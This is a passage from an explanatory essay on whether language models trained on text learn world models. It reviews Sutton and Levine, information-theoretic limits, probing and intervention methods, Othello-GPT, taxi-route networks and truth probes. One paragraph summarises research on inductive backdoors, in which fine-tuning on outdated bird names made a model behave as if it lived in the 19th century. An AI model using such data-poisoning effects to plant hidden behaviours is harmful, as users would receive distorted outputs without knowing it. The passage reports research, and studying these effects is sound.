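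On this view, a language model's lack of a goal, which Sutton considers a defect, is normal, because libraries don't have goals either. A library can contain a great deal of truth about the world, but it does not act. Once developers use RL to train a model to achieve results in an environment, the comparison to a library fits the model's knowledge from pre-training better than what it learns through RL.

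### A model of people as part of a world model

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, agrees with much of Sutton's description but draws a different conclusion. In the 2022 essay *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, he writes that a language model is a model of people or, most literally, of the keys they press. Nothing in its training rewards success at a task. It is more likely to produce the right answer to a mathematics problem only because people type wrong answers less often.

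Levine nevertheless thinks RL can make good use of such a model. When an agent's task is to deal with people, those people are its environment. For example, a tutor deciding whether to give a hint needs to predict what the student will do next. A model of what students say therefore supplies part of the transition model, and Sutton's contrast between what a person would say and what will happen largely disappears.

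Levine describes an experiment with offline RL, which learns from recorded interactions instead of new ones. An agent asked questions to work out which picture another speaker had in mind. The researchers trained three versions of the agent on the same recorded conversations. One earned reward for questions that led to the right picture. Another also lost reward for questions that drew a yes or no, and a third lost reward for any uninformative answer, such as "I don't know". The penalties depended on the other speaker's words, so an agent had to learn which questions produced which answers. Levine says the task is not especially challenging. The agent could have learned this from the recorded conversations as well as from pre-training, so the experiment does not show how much pre-training contributed. Levine wrote that it was unclear how far ordinary pre-training could reduce the data that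 RL needs.

By 2025 Levine was more doubtful that language models reveal how minds learn. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, he proposes that the models may acquire their mind-like abilities by observing the products of human minds and making a crude copy of how those minds work. If so, the fact that a simple algorithm produced these abilities may not mean that the brain uses a similar one. He thinks this copying explains why predicting video had not produced comparable results. Networks trained on text can copy some of people's mental representations without discovering how people formed them, which is close to Sutton's diagnosis that the ability to keep learning is missing. But the copied representations are still representations of things in the world, such as doors.

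Levine also thinks that human selection makes text easier to learn from. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he described a camera pointed at a street. A network trained to predict everything in view could work endlessly on the clouds before it learned to predict the pedestrians, whereas people writing about the scene have already picked out what they care about. His company builds its robot controllers on a model pre-trained on images and text. It trains them by imitation first because, without prior knowledge, they would take far too long to learn from their own experience.

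As an example of such knowledge, he mentioned a sign warning of a slippery floor. A language model can reasonably guess what will happen to someone who walks there, so a robot doesn't have to fall to find out. This is a prediction of an event, contrary to Sutton's claim. Almost anybody could make the same prediction, and many people have written it down.

### How much information text can hold

In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of things. *The cave allegory revisited*, a post on the Alignment Forum, likens GPT to a blind oracle in a deeper cave, which hears the prisoners talking and tries to predict the next syllable. Information theory gives this picture an exact form. Let W be the state of the world, Z everything that writers took in about it, and T the text they produced:

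W → Z → T

The arrows mean that the world affects the text only through the writers. If something changes and no writer takes it in, the text stays the same. The mutual information I(W; T) is the number of bits by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the world, on average. The information that Z and T together give about W can be split up in two ways:

I(W; Z, T) = I(W; Z) + I(W; T | Z) = I(W; T) + I(W; Z | T)

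Because the text depends on the world only through Z, it adds nothing once Z is known, and I(W; T | Z) is zero. The remaining terms give

I(W; T) = I(W; Z) − I(W; Z | T) ≤ I(W; Z)

The data-processing inequality implies that text holds no more information about the world than its writers took in, and that a network trained only on that text cannot hold more either.

Suppose a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, so learning its state gives one bit of information. A witness who judges the state correctly 90 per cent of the time has 0.53 bits of that information. If she writes the opposite of what she believes 10 per cent of the time, her report is right 82 per cent of the time and contains 0.32 bits.

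The inequality shows that there is a ceiling, but not how low it is. Even a report that carries only 0.32 bits gives some information about the door. A similar ceiling applies to people, who learn about the world through their senses, and to robots, which use cameras and other sensors.

Writers can also record more than they understand. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars without knowing that its orbit was an ellipse, and Johannes Kepler worked this out from Brahe's records. A network trained on text could likewise infer facts that none of the writers knew.

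By the same reasoning, a model can learn only so much from data it generates itself. Levine told Patel that an agent can use invented experience to rehearse and consider alternatives, but that information about the world has to come from outside. Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake" because a small program can generate only a small world. RL in a real environment is different because the agent makes its own observations, E, which do not come from the writers. The ceiling then becomes I(W; Z, E), which is higher whenever E contains information about the world that the writers missed.

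### Many writers together

Z stands for all the writers together, who can know much more than any one of them. Suppose nine witnesses independently look at the door, each as reliable as the one above. Each report is right 82 per cent of the time, but the majority of the nine is right almost 99 per cent of the time. A reader who has never seen the door can therefore judge it better than any of the witnesses, who each judge it correctly 90 per cent of the time. This depends on the witnesses making separate mistakes. If all nine copied the same newspaper, reading them all would be no better than reading the newspaper.

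Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a network can outperform the people it imitates. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the text of chess games from the website Lichess, using only games between players below a chosen rating. The training data included the moves and outcome of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

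Perfect imitation would not have been enough. If there are k players and player i chooses moves with probabilities fᵢ, the ideal predictor learns their average:

f̄ = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / k

A network that picks its moves at random with these probabilities earns the players' average reward, which cannot exceed the best player's. Its reward can change at a low temperature, a setting that makes it choose its most probable move nearly every time.

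Suppose three players face three equally common kinds of position, with ten possible moves in each. If each player knows the right move in a different kind and guesses in the other two, each is right 40 per cent of the time. In every position, the average of their probabilities is 40 per cent for the right move and under 7 per cent for each of the others. A network that always takes the most probable move is then always right, because this works like a majority vote and removes mistakes that the players do not share.

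At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays the move it rates most probable, the networks trained on chess players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual formula, a 500-point advantage means an expected score of about 95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from much better play in a small share of positions. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data. The experiment refutes the idea that an imitator can never be better than its sources. It gives no reason to expect an imitator to correct a mistake that most of its sources make, because choosing the most common move would repeat the mistake.

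Levine's essay suggests another way a model could outperform the people it learns from. One support expert might calm an angry customer but get the technical answer wrong, while another solves a difficult fault for a customer who was patient from the start. Offline RL could in principle connect the two records and learn to calm the customer and then fix the fault, even if no expert in the data did both.

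### Records that are not descriptions

The argument from the data-processing inequality assumes that the world reaches text only through people's minds. Much of a corpus does not fit this assumption. A weather station's log depends on the temperature even if nobody looked at the thermometer. The record of a chess game contains the moves themselves, and a program's output shows what the computer did, whatever the programmer expected. If M stands for these mechanical records, the chain becomes

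W → (Z, M) → T

and the ceiling rises accordingly.

Bender and Koller imagine training a network on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but without a compiler or any examples of inputs and outputs. They argue that it would be unreasonable to expect the network to execute a program correctly. Real corpora do contain examples of inputs and outputs, because tutorials and bug reports often print a program next to its result. A network trained on such pages gets some evidence of what code does, as well as of how people write it.

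Mechanical records such as thermometer readings and logs can be independent of what people believe, but people still choose where to put the thermometer and which logs to publish. Their interests therefore affect what ends up in a corpus. A puzzling error message may appear in hundreds of forum posts, while a command that works as expected may hardly be mentioned.

### A strong and a weak version of the objection

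The strong version of the objection is that a network trained on text has no model of the world, only a model of what people say. In the weak version, the network has a partial model of the world, and human interests determine which parts are detailed. Sutton's statements to Patel express the strong version. The data-processing inequality supports only the weak version, because it limits how much information about the world text can contain but does not imply that text contains none.

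The strong version goes beyond the ceiling by claiming that networks learn verbal habits and don't use the facts behind them. Evidence against this claim would include a network that tracked the state of a situation as a text described it, or correctly predicted the result of an action that nobody had written about. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* notes that people who credit language models with world models also point to the similar internal representations of different large models. This is weaker evidence, because networks trained on much the same text might develop similar representations under either version.

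In 2026 Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that fluent use of language makes up 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence, but he did not say that they have a world model. Javed said on the same podcast that the skill to form new abstractions, learn world models and plan with them is "totally missing" from current systems. A network without that skill might still have learned a partial world model from people who had it.

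If the strong version is right, text may give an RL agent useful habits, but the agent has to discover the result of every action for itself. If the weak version is right, how much less practice the agent needs depends on what people have written about. A kitchen robot would need little practice to learn that a wet floor is dangerous, but a lot to learn how hard its own gripper must squeeze a wet plate.

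## Evidence that language models represent the state behind the text

Researchers test the strong version of the objection by looking in a network's activations for a representation of the situation a text describes. The clearest results come from small networks that take the moves of a board game as input. The evidence from models trained on ordinary text is thinner and harder to interpret.

### How a probe works

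Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a language model keeps track of the key in DoorKey. She runs thousands of written accounts of episodes through the model and saves the activations of one layer after each sentence, as a list of numbers x. She knows what happened in each episode, so she labels x with 1 if the agent holds the key at that moment and 0 if it doesn't. She then trains a small classifier to predict the label from x. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations:

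P(key in hand | x) = σ(w · x + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model itself doesn't change. Finally, she tests the probe on episodes that were not in its training data.

High probe accuracy means that the activations contain enough information to recover the label, but the model may not use that information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

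The probe may also infer the state from the text itself. Even a network with random weights preserves some of its input in its activations, so a probe could use traces of the sentence "she picked up the key" to work out who has the key. Experimenters therefore train the same probe on the activations of an untrained network and compare the results. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check, the control task, in which each word gets an arbitrary label. A probe that learns these labels well can memorise, so its success with the real labels is weaker evidence that the network represents them.

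Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures a probe against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy that simple features of the input allow without the network, and the ceiling is the accuracy that the full input allows. The probe's score is the share of the gap that it recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the presence of the words "picked up" predicts who has the key 85 per cent of the time, a probe with 91 per cent accuracy has closed only 40 per cent of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

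### How an intervention works

To find out whether the model uses the information, the experimenter changes the activations partway through the computation. With a linear probe, she can add a multiple of the direction v that stands for "key in hand":

x′ = x + αv

After editing the representation, the researcher lets the model continue the text. Suppose the text reads "She turned the handle, and the door", and the model predicted "stayed shut" before the edit. If it predicts "opened" afterward, the representation has a causal effect on the prediction. The researcher should also try a random edit of the same size, because any large change can alter the output.

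A successful edit shows that a representation can control a particular output, but the model may rely on something else in other situations. The edited activations may also be unlike any the model produces by itself. A failed edit is weak evidence against the representation, since the model may store the same information in several places.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) used both methods on a network they called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can affect squares on the far side of the board.

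The network had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It received only lists of moves, with nothing to indicate that the tokens stood for squares, that a board existed or what the rules were. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. In new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random play was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

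The moves in the larger dataset were random, so the network had no players' habits to copy. Memorised games could not explain the result either. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, and a network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4 per cent at the best layer, against 26.7 per cent for a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent in the trained network but only to 25.4 per cent in the random one. The probes were equally powerful for both networks, so the trained network must have done most of the computation needed to work out the board.

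To intervene, the researchers picked a square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. Later layers could partly undo the change by using information from before the edit, so the researchers repeated the edit in each following layer. They compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every move it wrongly included or left out. Across 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

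Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach, and on these boards the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data contained these boards, so the network could not have learned what usually follows them. This is strong evidence that the network works out legal moves from its representation of the board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes had performed poorly, which left some doubt about how much of the board the network had computed itself. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas the earlier probes had been trained to identify the disc's colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for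 one trained on "black", "white" or "empty".

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc is the product mp, with +1 for black. Suppose a linear probe could read the colour from m and p, with a score

w₁m + w₂p + b

that is positive for black and negative for white. Black discs occur when m and p are both +1 or both −1. Adding the scores for these two cases gives 2b, which must be positive. White discs occur when m and p have opposite signs. Adding those scores also gives 2b, which must now be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. A network that stores m and p separately therefore has all it needs to know the colour, but a linear probe cannot read it.

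Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's representation of the board by adding the right directions to it. Pushing a square towards "mine" or "yours" left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Pushing a square towards "empty" erased its disc and left 0.02 errors. Another direction marked the discs that the latest move had flipped, and removing it for one disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore represents changes to the board as well as the board itself.

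The network doesn't always depend on the complete board. From about the 30th move, it sometimes identified the legal moves in a layer before the one where its board became fully correct, more often towards the end of the game. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Nanda and colleagues found that editing the network's board still worked in the second half of the game, which suggests that the network combines the board with such shortcuts.

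Garg tested these findings against a baseline classifier that records who placed each disc but ignores flips. It labels 80 per cent of squares correctly. In his replication, the linear probe for black and white scored only 74 per cent, so it gave no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99 per cent, which rules out the possibility that it merely read off who had played where. It closed 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, which is exactly 100 per cent because the moves determine the board.

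The Othello result holds across several architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test that matched internal features to the board without labels, and that the models' features were very similar. Because the models learned this from Othello moves, the experiment doesn't show what ordinary text teaches.

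### A board computed by local rules

A person could work out the board by replaying the game, flipping discs after each move. This can take up to 60 steps, each depending on the last, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for the method it uses instead. They concluded that it probably combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board, though they could not rule out that it also uses one compact procedure.

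One of these rules applies when a player has played on A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. The network then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but it is wrong if, for example, B4 holds a disc of the player about to move. Later layers usually correct the mistake. The researchers found that the network's representation of many squares switched back and forth between "mine" and "theirs" from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding up rough rules.

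The network finds legal moves in a similar way. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. Each is a particular line of opposing discs with one of the player's own at the end. Lin and colleagues found that single neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Removing such neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 per cent on average. Removing similar neurons from the last layer raised it by 15 per cent, because these neurons suppress the move. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because corner squares are almost never playable early on.

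Later work automated the search for such neurons. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that researchers have found the neurons for the trapping rule mostly in layers 5 and 6.

Rough rules leave some errors that an exact procedure would avoid. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves was low for most of the game but reached 7.1 per cent by move 58. The original error rate was far lower because it counted only the most probable move. The network also has to infer when a player has no legal move and must pass, since the transcripts don't mark passes. Garg found that the network's most probable move was legal in 98.67 per cent of positions after a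 pass, compared with 99.94 per cent overall.

Cao and colleagues also gave the network games that contained an illegal move. Linear probes could tell illegal moves from legal ones, and could tell a move onto an occupied square from one that trapped nothing or was made out of turn. The size of the change in activations from one move to the next was a weaker signal, but it needed no labels. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The network has therefore learned something about which moves break the rules, not just a list of likely continuations.

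### Whether local rules count as a world model

Othello-GPT has a world model by the robot-vacuum definition, which Li later published with Viégas and Wattenberg. It qualifies because a simple read-out recovers the board from its activations. The definition doesn't require the network to compute the board elegantly. Zhu defines a world model even more broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions and may leave out details. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the network learned a hidden model of the board and the rules.

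Local rules in a network are not evidence that it lacks a model. A reader of Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks. If a computer performed them all at once, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated operations and miss the algorithm.

Othello-GPT's reliance on rules about particular squares affects how far its model of the game extends. Someone who understands how discs are trapped can play on a ten-by-ten board without practice. A rule about A4, B4 and C4 is useless for the new squares, so the network would have to learn separate rules for them. Othello-GPT has a transition model in the sense that it can update its representation of the board after legal moves in this particular game, but it has not learned how discs are trapped in a form that it could apply to other boards.

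The training data also matters. According to Cao and colleagues, Keyon Vafa and others found that the version trained on championship games sometimes treats two identical boards as different. It accepts a next move after one opening but rejects the same move after another opening that leads to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The version trained on random play did not have this problem. Li and colleagues' board probes were also less accurate for the championship version, where their lowest error was 9.4 per cent.

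Random games include strange positions that good players avoid, but the random dataset was also far larger, so either the range of positions or the amount of data could explain the difference. The comparison with championship games matters for language models because people choose what to do and what to write down, as championship players choose their moves. Vafa's experiments on navigation and orbits raise the same concern about other networks.

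### From games to programs and stories

Othello transcripts have a property that most text lacks. The list of moves determines the board completely, so in the notation used for the information in text,

H(W | T) = 0

where W is the board and T the transcript. Predicting the next move and predicting what can happen next in the game are also almost the same task. Othello-GPT therefore refutes the claim that next-token prediction can produce nothing but surface statistics, but it gives little indication of what a network learns from unreliable and incomplete reports.

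In work published in 2023, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around a small grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the text never showed the grid in between. As the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard used probes to predict the robot's intermediate states, such as the direction it was facing after each command. The probes became more accurate as the language model's training went on.

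The probe itself might have learned to run the program, using a record of the commands in the model's activations. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, so that the same program would take the robot along a different path, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the same activations. If the probes were working only from the list of commands, they should have predicted both sets of states about equally well. The new probes did much worse, so the activations must have reflected the commands' original meanings.

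The experiment shows that a model can fill in unseen steps between a recorded start and end. It doesn't settle Bender and Koller's doubt about a network trained on code alone, because this model was also trained on inputs and outputs.

For stories and instructions in English, the evidence is less clear. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas fine-tuned two pre-trained language models on short artificial texts in which objects change state. They found that information about the current state was "at least weakly encoded" in the models' activations.

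### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of places through Meta's Llama-2 models, which were trained on ordinary text. They then trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. They also trained probes to predict dates for historical figures, works of entertainment and newspaper headlines.

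The probes scored well, but names often contain clues to a place's location. Some of the American names in the data included the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg measured how well a classifier could do using only short sequences of letters in the names. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in location or date that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

| Target | Letters of the name only | Probe on Llama-2 7B | Probe on Llama-2 70B |
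|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Worldwide, the probes recovered 70 to 77 per cent of what spelling left unexplained, so the models clearly hold geographical knowledge beyond what spelling provides. In New York City, the probe on the smaller model did worse than spelling, and the larger model's advantage was within the margin of error. The models may have a finer map of the city, but these scores are not evidence of one.

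A probe can score well even if the model has nothing like a map. Suppose the model has one feature for places in France and another for places in Japan. A probe can assign a latitude and longitude to each feature and locate most towns roughly, because countries differ in position much more than towns within a country do. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on regions left out of the probes' training. In New York City, the probes did only slightly better than chance on the omitted boroughs.

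An intervention gives better evidence that models use geographical facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt didn't mention Texas, but features for Texas became active. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which suggests it had been using the unstated fact that Dallas is in Texas. However, many documents contain that fact, and it doesn't change as the position of a disc or a key does.

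### Facts scattered across the training data

A model could also learn something that no single document contains. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They trained a language model further on statements of the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a made-up label. Afterwards, the model could say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

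The distances determine the answer. A city about 1,050 kilometres from Madrid lies somewhere on a circle around Madrid. If it is also about 1,100 kilometres from Rome, it can only be in Paris or northern Algeria. A distance of about 340 kilometres from London rules out Algeria.

The model need not have done any geometry, because pre-training had already taught it about Paris, including how far it is from other cities. Further training could have reduced the loss by making the new label work like the name "Paris". The model would still have inferred a hidden fact from separate pieces of evidence, but it would have relied on people's descriptions of Paris to do so. The same researchers found that models trained only on the results of coin flips could report that a coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function. The ability was unreliable,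 especially in smaller models and with complicated structures.

The hidden fact may also concern the writer. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century even on topics unrelated to birds, and mentioned the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The best explanation of the bird names was an author from that period, so the model learned to write like one. This was a sensible guess about where the text came from, but it made the model's statements about the present wrong.

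### True statements and accepted statements

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of truth in the activations of Llama-2 models. They trained probes to distinguish true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. Without further training, the probes classified English translations of Spanish words as correct or incorrect with 97 per cent accuracy. Garg found that a classifier based on wording alone scored 49 per cent on the same transfer from numbers to translations, no better than chance. The models must therefore represent something that true statements about different subjects have in common.

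The probe could be tracking truth or what a well-informed writer would accept. The two nearly always agree on number comparisons, dictionary translations, the location of Paris and the birth dates of famous people. To separate them, a researcher would need statements that most writers get wrong but that a model could correct from other evidence in its training data, such as measurements. A probe that tracks truth would agree with the measurements rather than with most writers.

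The evidence from probes is not yet any stronger for the rival idea that models mainly represent people. Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat, and reported accuracies of 94 to 98 per cent. Garg's classifier reached 92 to 98 per cent using only words and letters from the conversations. Language models had produced the conversations by playing users with these attributes, so the wording revealed most of the attributes.

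Othello-GPT and Jin and Rinard's model are enough to reject the strong objection as a general claim about learning from text. Experiments on models trained on ordinary text support the weaker position that these models represent parts of the world that people have described often and mostly correctly. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, partly because outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of leading commercial models. More capable models may represent changing situations in finer detail, but researchers cannot tell whether they do from better answers alone.

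## Evidence that the learned representations are incomplete or inconsistent

A network can predict moves almost perfectly and still have an inconsistent model of the world in which they take place. Keyon Vafa of Harvard and his co-authors built tests for such inconsistencies and applied them to networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits. They concluded that the networks had not learned the worlds behind their data. Two studies from 2026 re-examined these results and found more structure than Vafa's tests had shown.

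### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Researchers often check a network's model of a game by counting how many of its predicted moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect 4 to show how this can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board.

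They also prove that a network has completely recovered the rules if it predicts exactly which next tokens are legal after every possible history. But a network that is nearly always right may still be far from recovering the rules. This weakens the argument that a good text predictor must model what the text describes.

Their tests apply to any world that works as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and action. In a street map, for example, the junctions are states and the turns are actions. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that for any two distinct states, some sequence of actions is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so checking one move at a time can miss the difference.

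### Two tests on a map with four junctions

Suppose a town has four junctions at the corners of a square: A in the north-west, B in the north-east, C in the south-west and D in the south-east. Two-way streets join A to C, C to D and D to B, but no street joins A to B. A taxi can therefore go only south (S) from A or B, north (N) or east (E) from C, and north or west (W) from D. Every ride starts at C, and the network receives only the list of moves.

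The compression test compares two routes that end at the same junction. For example, "N" and "E W N" both lead to junction A. A network with a coherent map would accept the same continuations after either route.

The distinction test compares routes that end at different junctions. For example, "N" leads to A and "E N" leads to B. The only legal next move from either junction is S, so one move cannot distinguish them, but two moves can, because "S E" is legal only from A and "S W" only from B.

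A network could track only whether the taxi is in the north or the south. In the north it would predict S. In the south it would give N the highest probability and split the rest between E and W. It would drive back and forth between A and C for ever, but its most probable move would always be legal. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls a model sound if the move it picks is legal after every legal sequence, so this network is sound. It also passes the compression test, because all routes to a given junction end in the same half of town, but it fails the distinction test by accepting "S E" and "S W" from both A and B.

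Another network might also track the side of town, but place the taxi in the east whenever the route contains an E. It would correctly distinguish "N" from "E N", but it would fail the compression test because it accepts "S E" after "N" and rejects it after "E W N", even though both routes end in the same place.

Vafa and colleagues turn these results into scores. In the compression test, a pair of routes scores 1 if the network accepts the same continuations after both and 0 if it does not. The distinction test has two scores. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing:

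recall = |T ∩ M| / |T|

Here T is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other, and M is the set that the network accepts after one route but not after the other. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent. Recall is the share of T that is also in M. Among two-move continuations, T for A against B contains only "S E", which is not in M for the north–south network, so that network's recall is 0. Precision is the share of M that is also in T, which is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

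### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For the full-scale test, Vafa and colleagues used the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence contained the origin, the destination and a list of turns. They generated the turns as shortest paths, as shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, or as random walks.

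| Training routes | Most probable move legal | Probe finds the junction | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When the network trained on shortest paths planned routes between pairs of junctions that were not in its training data, 97 per cent of the routes were the shortest possible. But its compression score shows that it nearly always treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

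The researchers then drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm used a real street wherever one fitted a route and added a false one only when none did. The map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes in which they had corrupted random turns at the network's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not random.

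When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-path network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid rides fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk network still completed 74 per cent of its rides when they replaced three quarters of its turns. The shortest-path data contained no wrong turns, so it had no examples of a taxi recovering from one. An agent that explores by trial and error makes wrong turns constantly, so a prior of this kind would fail early in its exploration.

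### Whether the fault lay in the map or in the navigation

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the network's activations at each junction to get a direction for that junction. In new rides, these directions correctly identified 99.6 per cent of the junctions at least 90 per cent of the time.

They also edited the taxi's position. They chose two junctions that were each one move from the destination but required different moves, then subtracted the direction for the taxi's real junction and added the direction for the other. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network made the correct move for the new position. It never made that move without the edit, and made it 8 per cent of the time when the edit used the directions of random junctions.

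The researchers also tested the network's knowledge of the streets by inserting the direction for a junction, giving the network a move, and measuring which junction's direction grew most. The junction whose direction grew most was the correct next one for 76.6 per cent of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network therefore learned an imperfect transition model, in the RL sense, entirely from next-token prediction.

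The network had trouble tracking its position on the map. It represents each of more than 4,500 junctions as a direction, mostly within 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap and activating one partly activates others. On long rides, the signal for the true junction weakens and the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. The network then makes a move that is legal at the wrong junction but not at the taxi's real position. Rides in Vafa's map test had a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in training.

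Beckmann and colleagues checked this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct junction after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, and in every pair, including the 94 that failed, the activations identified the right junction at the end of both routes. When they moved the destination farther away and left the routes unchanged, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The compression score therefore depends heavily on how hard the rest of the ride is, and a low score does not show that the network no longer represents where the two routes ended.

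This is a strong reply to the claim that the random-walk network had no proper map, but it does not extend to the two networks trained on shortest paths. By the same measure, only 12.7 per cent of junctions were reliably identifiable in one of them and 17.1 per cent in the other. Both networks represented the direction of the destination, and this influenced their turns, so they could head the right way without reliably representing where they were.

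The training objective may also contribute. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, can look back at all earlier tokens each time it makes a prediction. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that it therefore has no need to compress the past into one consistent summary. A complete summary b would satisfy

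p(future | b) = p(future | entire history)

and next-token prediction does not guarantee that a network forms one. They added a second objective, in which the network's present internal state and the next token must together predict its next internal state. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi networks of the same size, this raised the share of street connections that a probe could recover from 82 to 95 per cent. The compression score hardly changed, from 0.52 to 0.56.

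### Orbits and the law of gravity

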